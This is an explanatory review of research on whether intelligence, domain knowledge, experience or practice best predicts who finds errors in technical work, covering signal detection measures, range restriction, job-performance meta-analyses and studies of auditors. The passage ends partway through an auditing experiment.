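# General intelligence, domain knowledge and practice as predictors of skill at detecting errors in technical work

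## What is being compared, and how skill at finding errors is measured

Someone checks most technical work before others rely on it. Auditors go through company accounts, radiologists read X-rays, programmers review each other's code and scientists referee each other's papers. All of them miss errors, some far more than others. Three obvious explanations are that the better checkers are more intelligent, that they know more about the field, and that they have had more or better practice.

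AI has made this a practical question, because it can produce research faster than people can check it. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has instead tried to reduce submissions by capping how much one person may submit. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) discusses this cap in the context of a surge of low-quality work made with AI.

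An organiser who has to recruit reviewers on that scale, or pick fifty for the papers that matter most, has to decide whether to look for people with more intelligence, more knowledge of the field or more practice. These differ a lot in how hard they are to acquire. A course can teach statistics in a few months, and working through a career's worth of cases takes decades, but raising adult intelligence by 30 IQ points is still only a proposal.

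### The predictors and their tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are very different. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and John Carroll later found the same pattern in all of the more than 400 studies he re-analysed. General intelligence, or g, is what the tests have in common. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, attribute to g about 40% of the differences in scores when people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, and chance. Researchers measure g with an IQ test or a statistical summary of several tests. The average IQ is 100, and one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores vary, is 15 points. Nobody knows what causes g, but it is still useful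 for prediction because two different sets of tests rank people in much the same order, and scores at age 11 correlate 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that don't depend on learned facts. The standard test is Raven's matrices, in which the person sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing and picks the missing pattern from eight candidates. Working memory capacity is how much a person can hold in mind while processing something else. In one typical test, the person judges whether a grid is symmetrical, then memorises the position of a red square. After up to five rounds of this, the person recalls all the positions in order.

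Working memory and reasoning are closely related. Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which “working memory” are we talking about?*, gave 1,272 people several tests of each and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two abilities, after statistically extracting what the tests of each ability had in common. The correlation between any single memory test and any single reasoning test was only 0.13 to 0.45. Studies of checkers often have time for only one short test, so a weak result may be due as much to the test as to the ability. Tests that share a label can also measure different things. Many researchers measure working memory with the n-back, in which people watch a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Its scores had an average correlation of just 0.25 with scores on tests like the one with the red squares. Burgoyne and colleagues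 think the n-back mostly measures how well people discard outdated information, while the other tests measure how well people retain information. A checker plausibly needs both, to keep an early definition in mind and to drop a first reading that turns out to be wrong.

Domain knowledge means the facts, methods and patterns of one field. For an auditor, it includes the accounting rules and the places where errors usually occur in the figures. Researchers measure it with tests, and the scores correlate substantially with intelligence. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) cites a correlation of 0.46 between the US armed forces' general aptitude test and tests of job knowledge.

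Experience is time spent or cases handled. It's easier to count than knowledge is to test, so employers and researchers often use it as a proxy for knowledge, but it's a poor one. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 44 samples covering 11,785 workers and found a correlation of 0.06 between job performance and work experience gained before joining the organisation. When they counted only experience relevant to the present job, the correlation was 0.07. Prior experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started. In medicine the relationship may even be negative. *Systematic review* (2005), on doctors' years in practice, started from evidence that more experienced doctors give worse care.

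Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, held that very high performance requires long experience, but that long experience often fails to produce it. Harwell and Southwick list the idea that experience or reputation identifies an expert among the common misconceptions about this research. Experience may teach checkers especially little because they often don't find out which errors they missed. An auditor who overlooks a misstated figure usually hears nothing more about it, and twenty years of this can make someone more confident without making them much better at finding errors.

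In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) used the term "deliberate practice" for effortful activities designed to improve performance, and argued that the accumulated amount of it tracks differences even among elite performers. *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016) describes the conditions such practice must meet. A teacher chooses the task for the individual, the task has a clear goal, and informative feedback follows at once. A checker would meet these conditions by working through files with known errors under a tutor and learning after each file which errors they missed. Ordinary reviewing meets almost none of them. Researchers generally measure deliberate practice by asking people to estimate their past hours, which is not very reliable, and they disagree about which hours count. *Summing Up Hours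 of Any Type of Practice* objects to a meta-analysis that used the term far more broadly.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Scoring a checker requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers often put mistakes into the material on purpose, which is called seeding, and count how many each person reports. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a checker reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker reports as errors. A hit rate means very little without the false-alarm rate, because anyone can reach 100% by reporting every item as an error.

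Signal detection theory separates the two things that a hit rate mixes together. Every item leaves the checker with some degree of suspicion. Errors arouse more of it on average than correct items do, but the two ranges overlap. The checker objects whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and also produces more false alarms. Only a better separation between the two ranges can raise hits and cut false alarms together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures that separation in SDs:

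d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 produce a d′ of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.00. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell errors from correct items at all.

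Now take three invented checkers, who each go through a manuscript of 200 steps, 20 of them wrong.

| Checker | Errors found (of 20) | Correct steps challenged (of 180) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.70 |
| Carla | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.54 |

Anna and Ben have the same d′, apart from rounding, but a simple count would make Anna look much better because she finds 60% more errors. She objects 52 times and he objects 18 times, and if Ben lowered his threshold to match hers, he would find about 16 errors too. Carla is better than both, because she finds as many errors as Anna and challenges no more correct steps than Ben. An editor might still prefer Anna to Ben where a missed error does serious harm and a false objection wastes only ten minutes. But that is a preference for a lower threshold,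 and the editor could satisfy it by telling Ben to be more suspicious.

People have mistaken differences in threshold for differences in skill. In 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland reported that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This seemed disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that they differed partly in how readily they reported an abnormality. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the remedy was to have radiologists review all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because their threshold has risen while their sensitivity has stayed about the same.

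The measure has limits. It assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for errors and for correct items, and where that fails, d′ shifts with the threshold after all. Researchers can get round this by asking for graded confidence instead of a yes or no. They then plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. (If the bell-curve assumptions hold, Anna and Ben both come out at about 0.88.)

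A deeper problem is that a false-alarm rate requires a count of correct items, and a research paper has no definite number of them. One reader might divide a page into ten claims and another into a hundred. An objection that matches no seeded error may also be right, because the original authors made mistakes too. Researchers who use such material often have little more than the number of seeded errors each person found, so people like Anna get credit they haven't earned.

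### Correlation and shares of variance

Studies of how intelligence or knowledge relates to error detection mostly report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a group finds an average of 10 out of 20 seeded errors, with a standard deviation (SD) of 4, and intelligence correlates 0.30 with the number found. Then people one SD above the average in intelligence find about 1.2 more errors (0.30 × 4) than the average person.

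Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance (the square of the SD) that is explained, here 0.09, or 9% of the differences between people. "Explained" is a statistical term and doesn't imply a cause. The same result sounds useful when stated as 1.2 errors and negligible when stated as 9%, and writers on both sides of the argument about intelligence have used this to their advantage. Hambrick and colleagues argue that r is the right guide for practical decisions. They reproduce a table for employers showing that if 20% of applicants would succeed in a job, hiring the top tenth on a test that correlates 0.30 with success raises the success rate among those hired to 37%.

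Added variance is the variance a predictor explains beyond what the predictors already in the calculation explain. In a study of pianists that Hambrick and colleagues describe, deliberate practice explained 45% of the variance in sight-reading, and working memory capacity added 7.4%. The two predictors were almost uncorrelated in that group, so working memory capacity alone would explain about the same 7.4%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27.

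Overlapping predictors are harder to interpret because the share of variance each explains depends on which enters the calculation first. Suppose knowledge correlates 0.50 with errors found, intelligence correlates 0.30 with errors found, and the two correlate 0.46 with each other, as they do in the military data. If knowledge goes in first, it explains 25% of the variance and intelligence adds 0.6%. If intelligence goes in first, it explains 9% and knowledge adds nearly 17%. Most of what intelligence contributes in this example is already included in the knowledge score, so the 0.6% doesn't show that intelligence hardly matters to checking.

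### How intelligence could help a checker

Intelligence may help directly while a reader is checking the work. A more intelligent reader may hold a definition from page 2 in mind while reading page 9, or see that a conclusion doesn't follow even though every sentence leading to it looks fine. If this is the main way intelligence helps, a clever outsider should do quite well in an unfamiliar field, and any gain in intelligence should help with the next piece of work the reader checks.

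Intelligence can also help earlier, because people who learn faster know more after the same training and can use that knowledge to find errors. In the example with overlapping predictors, a standard path calculation splits the correlation of 0.30 into a direct effect of about 0.09 and an effect through knowledge of about 0.21. This split assumes that intelligence leads to knowledge and never the reverse, although education does seem to raise test scores a little. The gains through knowledge take years, and a good course might give people of ordinary ability many of the same gains.

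Intelligence may also make existing knowledge more useful. Two reviewers may both know that a statistical test requires independent observations, but only one may notice that the patients in a trial came from the same few families. Statisticians test for this as an interaction. For example, an extra SD of intelligence might help checkers who know little find one more error and those who know a lot find three more. It is equally conceivable that knowledge can substitute for intelligence, because a checker who recognises an error on sight doesn't need to work it out. A similar pattern appeared among geologists mapping bedrock, where spatial ability predicted accuracy only among those with less geological knowledge.

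### Range restriction and mixed samples

Among professional basketball players, height has almost no correlation with how well they play, and sometimes a negative one, even though height is useful in basketball. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, use this example to illustrate range restriction, in which a correlation shrinks because the people in a sample vary little on the predictor. Range restriction is common in studies of auditors, doctors and scientists, because these people have passed years of exams that reward intelligence.

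The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that intelligence would correlate 0.50 with errors found if researchers could train a cross-section of all adults and test them. Suppose also that the members of a profession vary half as much in intelligence as adults in general, with an SD of 7.5 IQ points instead of 15. If r is the correlation among adults in general and u the ratio of the two SDs, the correlation within the profession is

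ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²) = 0.25 / 0.90 = 0.28

The correlation weakens, and the variance explained drops from 25% to about 8%. But each extra IQ point still helps people find the same number of additional errors, so intelligence is as useful as before.

Selection can reverse the correlation between intelligence and performance as well as weaken it. When a firm hires on a mixture of intelligence and diligence, the less intelligent people it hires tend to be very diligent, so the correlation among its employees can fall towards zero or below it.

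Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the unrestricted correlation. Across 23 military jobs, this correction raised the correlation between aptitude and hands-on performance from 0.26 to 0.38, according to figures quoted by Hambrick and colleagues. The correction assumes that the same straight-line relation holds among people who were not observed, which is a fairly strong assumption when those people could never have done the job.

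Range restriction also weakens the claim that IQ stops mattering above some level. Kell and Wai quote several writers who make this claim, including Ericsson and Pool, who say that IQ doesn't correlate with productivity among scientists. Small samples of experts, given tests that can't distinguish the top 1% from the top 0.01%, would create that impression whether or not it was true. Follow-ups of children who took a college entrance test at about age 12 suggest that it isn't. About 15% of those in the top 0.01% later held a patent, compared with 5% of a group that only had to reach the top 1%. These rates should have been roughly equal if ability had stopped mattering by the top 1%, though a patent is a crude marker of skill and doesn't measure skill at checking.

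A second distortion comes from putting novices and experts in one sample. In a hypothetical sample of 50 students and 50 auditors, the two groups have the same mean and spread of intelligence. The students find 4 seeded errors on average and the auditors 12, with an SD of 3 in each group. Within each group, intelligence correlates 0.50 with errors found, so it explains 25% of the variance of 9. Pooling the groups adds 16 to the variance, for a total of 25, because each group's mean is 4 errors from the overall mean of 8. The difference between students and auditors then explains 64% of the variance, and the share explained by intelligence falls from 25% to 9%, even though each person finds as many errors as before.

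Two studies of pilots handling air traffic control messages may show the effect in real data. In a sample of 86 pilots and 96 people who had never flown, measures of expertise added 37% to the variance that cognitive ability explained. In a similar study of 91 pilots, without the non-pilots, they added 28%. (The studies differed in other ways too, so the whole gap needn't come from the sampling.)

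The pooled figure of 64% is useful to a manager who is thinking of replacing students with auditors. It is nearly irrelevant to a manager choosing among auditors, who should use the correlation of 0.50 within that group.

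## What predicts skilled performance in general

Psychologists have been collecting correlations between such predictors and performance for about a century, mostly in ordinary jobs and to help employers hire. A separate literature on musicians, athletes and chess players debates the role of practice. Together, these studies show roughly how strong each predictor is in skilled work, though neither group was designed to explain who finds errors.

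### Intelligence, knowledge and experience at work

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on hiring and treated general intelligence as the central predictor of job performance. Its main estimate of how well intelligence predicts performance came from a US Department of Labor project with more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity, 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, and 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs. Tests of job knowledge correlated 0.48 with performance, and years of experience correlated 0.18.

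The raw correlations were lower. Schmidt and Hunter raised them to correct for errors in measuring performance, usually by supervisors' ratings, and for range restriction among the people hired. The second correction is now in serious doubt. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain an error in it they had identified a year earlier. To correct for range restriction, researchers need to know how much scores vary among applicants and among those hired. Only studies that test applicants and measure their performance later can provide both figures. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, who had almost never been hired using the test in question, so their range was usually not much restricted. Earlier reviewers applied the large correction from the applicant studies to all the studies.

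Suppose a test correlates 0.25 with performance among current employees, whose scores vary 90% as much as those of applicants. The proper correction raises the correlation to 0.28, but a correction borrowed from a firm whose employees vary only two-thirds as much as its applicants raises it to 0.36.

Sackett and colleagues set the old and new estimates side by side:

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Variance explained (revised) |
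|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.51 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job as a test) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

Results also vary a lot between studies. The middle 80% of the revised estimates run from about 0.13 to 0.49 for intelligence and from 0.23 to 0.57 for job knowledge, so intelligence is probably the better predictor in some jobs. Sackett and colleagues also report a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, in which the correlation for intelligence is even lower, at 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after.

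Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the revision's advice not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in such studies, but only if the employer hired on something that correlated above 0.70 with the test and accepted no more than a tenth of applicants. They doubt that the typical study was like that. Other critics object that the revision doesn't account for the complexity of jobs, which matters here because checking technical work is complex. If the old correction exaggerated the figures for all jobs in the same proportion, the 0.58 for professional and managerial work would fall to about 0.35.

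The revision makes a large difference to what intelligence adds once an employer has tested knowledge. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between the two at 0.48. With their validities, intelligence adds about 10 percentage points to the variance that knowledge explains. With the revised ones it adds about 2, while knowledge adds about 8 to what intelligence explains. (This is a rough calculation, since the three correlations come from different sets of studies.)

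Overall job performance is also much broader than checking. According to the newer meta-analysis, the fall in the correlation may be partly because employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as performance. A better guide to checking may be what Sackett and colleagues call maximum performance, meaning what people achieve when they try as hard as they can for a short time under observation. They expect intelligence to predict this better than it predicts everyday performance, which also depends on effort. An experiment with seeded errors measures something close to maximum performance. Ordinary refereeing is everyday performance, so intelligence may help less there than the experiments suggest.

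Some evidence about scientists comes from the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for entry to graduate school that consists of a general test and tests in particular subjects. According to figures that Hambrick and colleagues quote from a very large meta-analysis, the general test correlated 0.20 with how often others later cited a person's work and 0.10 with research productivity. The subject tests, which measure knowledge of the field, correlated 0.24 with citations and 0.21 with productivity. All of these correlations are small, even after correction. Citations and productivity are also only distantly related to the ability to find errors in someone else's paper.

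Experience predicts performance better in the first few years of a job than its low overall correlation suggests. Schmidt and Hunter report that among people with no more than five years in a job, experience correlated 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and 0.47 with performance on a work sample. After about five years, performance rose little with further experience. Experience is therefore useful to an employer comparing a beginner with someone in their fourth year, but much less useful for comparing someone with ten years and someone with twenty.

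### How intelligence turns into performance

Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, tried to separate the direct effect of intelligence from its effect through knowledge. They used path analysis on four studies with 1,474 people. In path analysis, researchers draw an arrow from each supposed cause to its effect. The number on an arrow is how many standard deviations the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay the same. Multiplying the numbers along a route gives the route's strength.

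In their diagram, intelligence and experience both have substantial effects on job knowledge, which has the strongest direct effect on work sample performance. The direct effects of intelligence and experience on performance are much weaker, so both help mainly by increasing what people know. When the researchers held experience constant, the effect of intelligence on knowledge became stronger. That makes sense, because among people who have had equal time to learn, differences in knowledge depend more on how fast they learn.

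Schmidt and Hunter later estimated that, in jobs without supervisory duties, the direct effect of intelligence on performance is only about 20% as large as its effect through knowledge, so about five-sixths of the total effect comes through knowledge. For supervisors, the direct effect is about 50% as large, so about two-thirds of the total comes through knowledge.

They also give a correlation of 0.38 between intelligence and work-sample performance. Intelligence and experience were uncorrelated in these data, so the 0.38 can be treated as the total effect of intelligence. If five-sixths of that effect comes through knowledge, the indirect effect is about 0.32 and the direct effect about 0.06. On these figures, someone who became one SD more intelligent overnight would at first perform only about 0.06 SD better, and would gain the other 0.32 SD by learning more over the following years.

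That may be too pessimistic for checkers. The people in the study had two or three years' experience on average, in jobs of intermediate complexity. They were apparently armour repairmen, armour crewmen, supply specialists and cooks, since Hambrick and colleagues describe a later paper by the same team that has 1,474 soldiers in those four jobs. A mathematician checking an unfamiliar proof has much more to work out than a cook who knows the procedure. The larger direct effect among supervisors also suggests that reasoning on the spot matters more when work is less routine. The direction of cause and effect is also an assumption, as it was in the earlier path calculation.

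The diagram also has arrows from knowledge and from the work sample to supervisors' ratings, and the arrow from knowledge was several times stronger. Supervisors apparently gave more credit for what people knew than for how well they did the tasks in the test. This is a reason to be careful with all the job-performance figures, since most of them are based on such ratings and may overstate how much knowledge matters.

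However, an experiment with an objective score gave a similar result. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* (2005), 200 undergraduates took an intelligence test and a written test of job knowledge, then ran a truck-dispatching office in a computer simulation. Job knowledge predicted their performance better than intelligence did and accounted for the effect of intelligence.

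### The dispute over practice

In a 1993 paper, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer argued that past and present practice largely accounts for differences in the level of skill people finally reach. They rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in some sports. Their main evidence came from 30 violin students in West Berlin, whom they divided by skill into three groups of ten. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By age 20 the best group had accumulated more than 10,000 hours on average, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600.

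Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know that there were groups. Practice still had a substantial effect, but it was considerably smaller than in the original study, and the accumulated hours no longer rose with each level of skill. Practice designed by a teacher also explained no more of the differences in skill than practice alone, which doesn't fit well with a theory that gives the teacher a central role.

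The largest test of whether practice predicts performance is *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. In the corrected results (*Corrigendum*, 2018), practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall: 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions rests on only seven results from 321 people, so it is weak evidence that practice wouldn't make better auditors. In the original analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance when people recalled their hours in an interview and 5% when they kept a log. People who have become good at something may overestimate how much they practiced, although the studies with logs probably differed in other ways too.

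Ericsson replied that most of these studies hadn't measured deliberate practice. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (Ericsson, 2020), he objected that the meta-analysis counted activities such as attending lectures and students studying alone. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, distinguish deliberate practice, which requires a teacher, from purposeful and naïve practice. Purposeful practice is the same sort of effort without the teacher, as when a chess player studies positions alone. Naïve practice is just doing the activity, which in a profession means doing the job. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after a correction for unreliable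 measurement.

The 61% depends heavily on the correction, which divides the 29% by the product of two reliabilities, one for the practice estimates and one for the performance measure. That product must have been about 0.48, which would fit reliabilities of roughly 0.7 each. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected figure would be 40%.

Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, accuse Ericsson of changing his criteria for deliberate practice. He sometimes wrote that a teacher must design the practice and sometimes that performers could design it themselves. He also rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis, including several of his own that he had earlier cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Hambrick and his colleagues have a good case on this point. They also cite a study of chess players in Buenos Aires, who reported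 needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to become masters, a nearly eightfold difference that poor memory can't easily explain.

Much of the debate is about differences between people, which are a poor guide to how much one person can improve. One college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling 7 digits to 79. If everyone trained equally and improved tenfold, practice would explain none of the remaining differences between them. So the finding that practice explains 1% of the differences in performance in professions doesn't show that training people to find errors is pointless.

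### Whether knowledge makes intelligence irrelevant

The circumvention-of-limits hypothesis is that knowledge lets people get around the limits of their general abilities. It came from examples like chess, where a master takes in a familiar position at a glance while a beginner has to keep track of the pieces one by one. If the hypothesis is right, intelligence should matter for beginners but matter less as they learn the field. Researchers have to test for this interaction between ability and knowledge, because a simple correlation between ability and performance can't show whether the effect of ability shrinks as knowledge grows.

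Schneider, Körkel and Weinert published the best-known evidence in its favour in 1989. They gave German schoolchildren a story about a soccer match and tested what they remembered, what they inferred and whether they noticed contradictions. Children who knew a lot about soccer did much better than those who didn't, and general aptitude made little difference among these soccer experts. Experts with low aptitude also did better than novices with high aptitude.

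Studies of adults found a different result. Hambrick and Engle (2002) had people with varying knowledge of baseball listen to simulated radio commentaries and then tested their memory of the games. Knowledge had by far the larger effect, but working memory capacity also helped, even among people who knew a lot about baseball. Working memory capacity also helped the pianists discussed earlier to sight-read, as much at high levels of practice as at low ones. Hambrick and colleagues describe a similar result for 155 students who played poker. Poker knowledge explained about 36% of the variance in their skills and working memory capacity another 7%, again with no sign that knowledge reduced the effect of working memory capacity.

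The evidence from chess is less clear. A 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and others, summarised by Hambrick and colleagues, covered 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and skill. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. This gap may not reflect circumvention, because nearly all the unranked players were young, nearly all the ranked ones were adults, and the two groups' skill was measured differently. In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, fluid intelligence correlated with choosing good moves at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

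Vaci and colleagues (2019) followed chess players through their careers instead of comparing different people at different levels. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster and reached a higher peak. Practice therefore widened the gap between more and less intelligent players, which is the opposite of circumvention.

Studies of other skilled work disagree on whether ability matters less as people gain knowledge or experience. Among geologists, as mentioned earlier, spatial ability stopped predicting the accuracy of maps once people knew enough. Among surgeons, spatial ability correlated 0.39 with skill in the less experienced group and only 0.02 in the more experienced group, but each group had fewer than 50 surgeons and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Many of these studies are too small to detect an interaction, so their failure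 to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

Studies of job performance have larger samples than the laboratory studies. In a US government database of 16,058 workers, the correlation between intelligence and supervisors' ratings fell somewhat with experience, but after ten years or more it was still 0.20, or 0.29 after correction. Among the soldiers, the correlation between intelligence and performance on work samples stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 throughout the first five years. These results make it unlikely that intelligence usually becomes irrelevant, although experience isn't the same as knowledge, and a soldier with five years' service may still have a lot to learn. A reasonable default assumption for checkers is that knowledge and intelligence each help, with knowledge usually helping more. The findings on geologists suggest that some tasks may be exceptions.

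### When experience teaches, and when knowledge blinds

Experience produces skill far more reliably in some fields than in others. In *Competence in Experts*, Shanteau (1992) sorted professions by how well their experts performed in published research. Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters did well, while clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers did badly. Physicians, nurses and auditors had mixed results. He attributed the difference to the tasks, arguing that experts do well when what they judge behaves consistently, similar problems recur and feedback is available.

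Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar conclusion, although Klein had spent his career admiring experts' intuition and Kahneman had spent his documenting its failures. They agreed that expert intuition is trustworthy only if the environment contains regular cues to what is going on and people can learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. If either condition is missing, an expert's confidence is no reason to trust their judgment more.

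The meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues supports the first condition. In its original figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency.

Errors in accounts or programs tend to recur in similar forms, so there are patterns to learn. But checkers rarely find out which errors they missed. Most of their feedback is about the errors they reported. This can teach them to make fewer false objections, but not to find more errors.

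Even well-learned knowledge can hinder performance. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position that they could win by a famous sequence of moves or by a shorter, less familiar one. The players quickly saw the famous solution. When asked for a shorter one, they said they were looking but couldn't find it, yet their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the famous solution. When the researchers altered the position so that the famous solution no longer worked, comparable players found the shorter one. In related experiments by the same team, the very strongest players mostly avoided this problem, so more knowledge may help overcome it.

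A reviewer could make the same mistake by recognising a standard argument on page 3 and then reading the rest as if it followed that argument. None of these studies tested this, and hardly any of the research on jobs, music or games measured how many errors people found. The soccer study comes closest, because children had to notice contradictions, but a child reading about a match is very different from an auditor reading a set of accounts.

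## Auditors finding errors in accounts

An audit is an outside check on a company's accounts. Auditors can't examine every transaction, so they first decide where errors are likely. They judge control risk, the chance that the company's own controls would miss a mistake, and analytical risk, the chance that the auditors' analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, would miss it. Much of the research on auditors' skill is about these judgments and the knowledge behind them. Bad judgments lead auditors to look in the wrong places, but even auditors who judge well may miss an error in the records they examine.

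### Ability, knowledge and years of experience

Bonner and Lewis (1990), in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, compared all three predictors in the same auditors. They measured performance in several audit tasks, then asked how much of the variation various measures of knowledge and ability could explain, and how much a simple measure of general audit experience could explain. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and ability explained the differences better than experience did. (They call the ability innate, which a test score can't establish.)

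Part of that advantage may arise only because several measures together nearly always explain more than one. Researchers can also choose a knowledge test to suit the task, which they can't do with years of service. Still, the result agrees with evidence from ordinary jobs, where tests of job knowledge predict performance far better than years of experience do.

Bonner and Lewis assumed that specific experiences and training create knowledge, which people then combine with ability to do a task. Libby and Luft turned a similar idea into a model in 1993, which Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997), in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience*, summarise. It amounts to two statements:

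knowledge = f(ability, experience)

performance = g(ability, knowledge)

Experience is missing from the second line of Libby and Luft's model, so it improves performance only by adding to knowledge. That was also its main effect in the path model of soldiers' job performance. Libby and Luft's model also predicts when ability matters, based on how structured the task is and how easy it is to learn.

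A task is structured if the problem and the relevant clues are well defined, the possible answers are few and the person needs little judgment. Tying each figure in the published accounts back to the ledger is structured. Working out why a company's profits rose while its cash fell is unstructured, because the auditor has to think of the possible causes, and there could be a dozen, some of them innocent. Many audit tasks fall in between. An auditor who rates control risk as low, medium or high knows what to look at and has only three possible answers, but still has to weigh the evidence.

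The model predicts that ability helps directly only in unstructured tasks. In a structured task, people who know the procedure just follow it. It also predicts that ability helps indirectly, through knowledge, where the learning environment is poor. If a firm teaches something thoroughly, nearly everyone learns it, but if people have to work it out from scattered cases, the quicker learners end up knowing more. Together these give four combinations, shown here with illustrative tasks:

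| | Good learning environment | Poor learning environment |
|---|---|---|
| Structured task | Ability makes little difference (tying figures to the ledger) | Ability helps people learn what they need (applying a written rule to a rare kind of contract) |
| Unstructured task | Ability helps people do the task (explaining an ordinary change in profit margins) | Ability helps in both ways (uncovering profits that managers have deliberately inflated) |

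Libby and Tan (1994), in *Modeling the determinants of audit expertise*, tested the model on data from Bonner and Lewis, and its predictions held in most cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the results had been published three years before the model. Bonner (1994) points out that researchers had often used task complexity to explain, after the fact, why studies of auditors' skill disagreed. The model would be more convincing if it predicted the results of a new study. The data also covered only auditors, and ability could have a larger direct effect among people the profession hadn't selected.

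Much of auditing is a poor learning environment. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, describe an auditor who judges a client's control risk to be very low and so does less detailed testing. If the judgment was wrong, the auditor has cut back the tests most likely to expose it. Analytical procedures may still turn up something odd, but only as indirect evidence. Davis and Solomon say that some judgments, such as how large an error must be to matter, have no correct value. Auditors then tend to be judged on whether they can defend their reasoning, and they may become better at defending it without becoming more accurate.

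### Knowledge of the particular task

Experienced auditors may do better than juniors because they have learned more, or because the less able juniors have left. To separate these explanations, Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, asked juniors with about two years' experience and managers with about six to judge both control risk and analytical risk. Both groups had training and practice in judging control risk, but only the managers had much of either in judging analytical risk. Managers should therefore do better at both tasks if they are simply more able, but mainly at judging analytical risk if the difference is knowledge.

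In the first experiment, 66 auditors from two firms each saw a list of 16 factors for one of the tasks and marked the ones they thought were relevant. Eight of the factors were relevant. The score was the number of relevant factors marked minus the number of irrelevant ones marked, so anyone who marked everything scored zero. At one firm, the managers clearly outscored the juniors on analytical risk and did about as well as them on control risk, as Bonner had predicted. At the other firm, the managers did no better than the juniors on either task.

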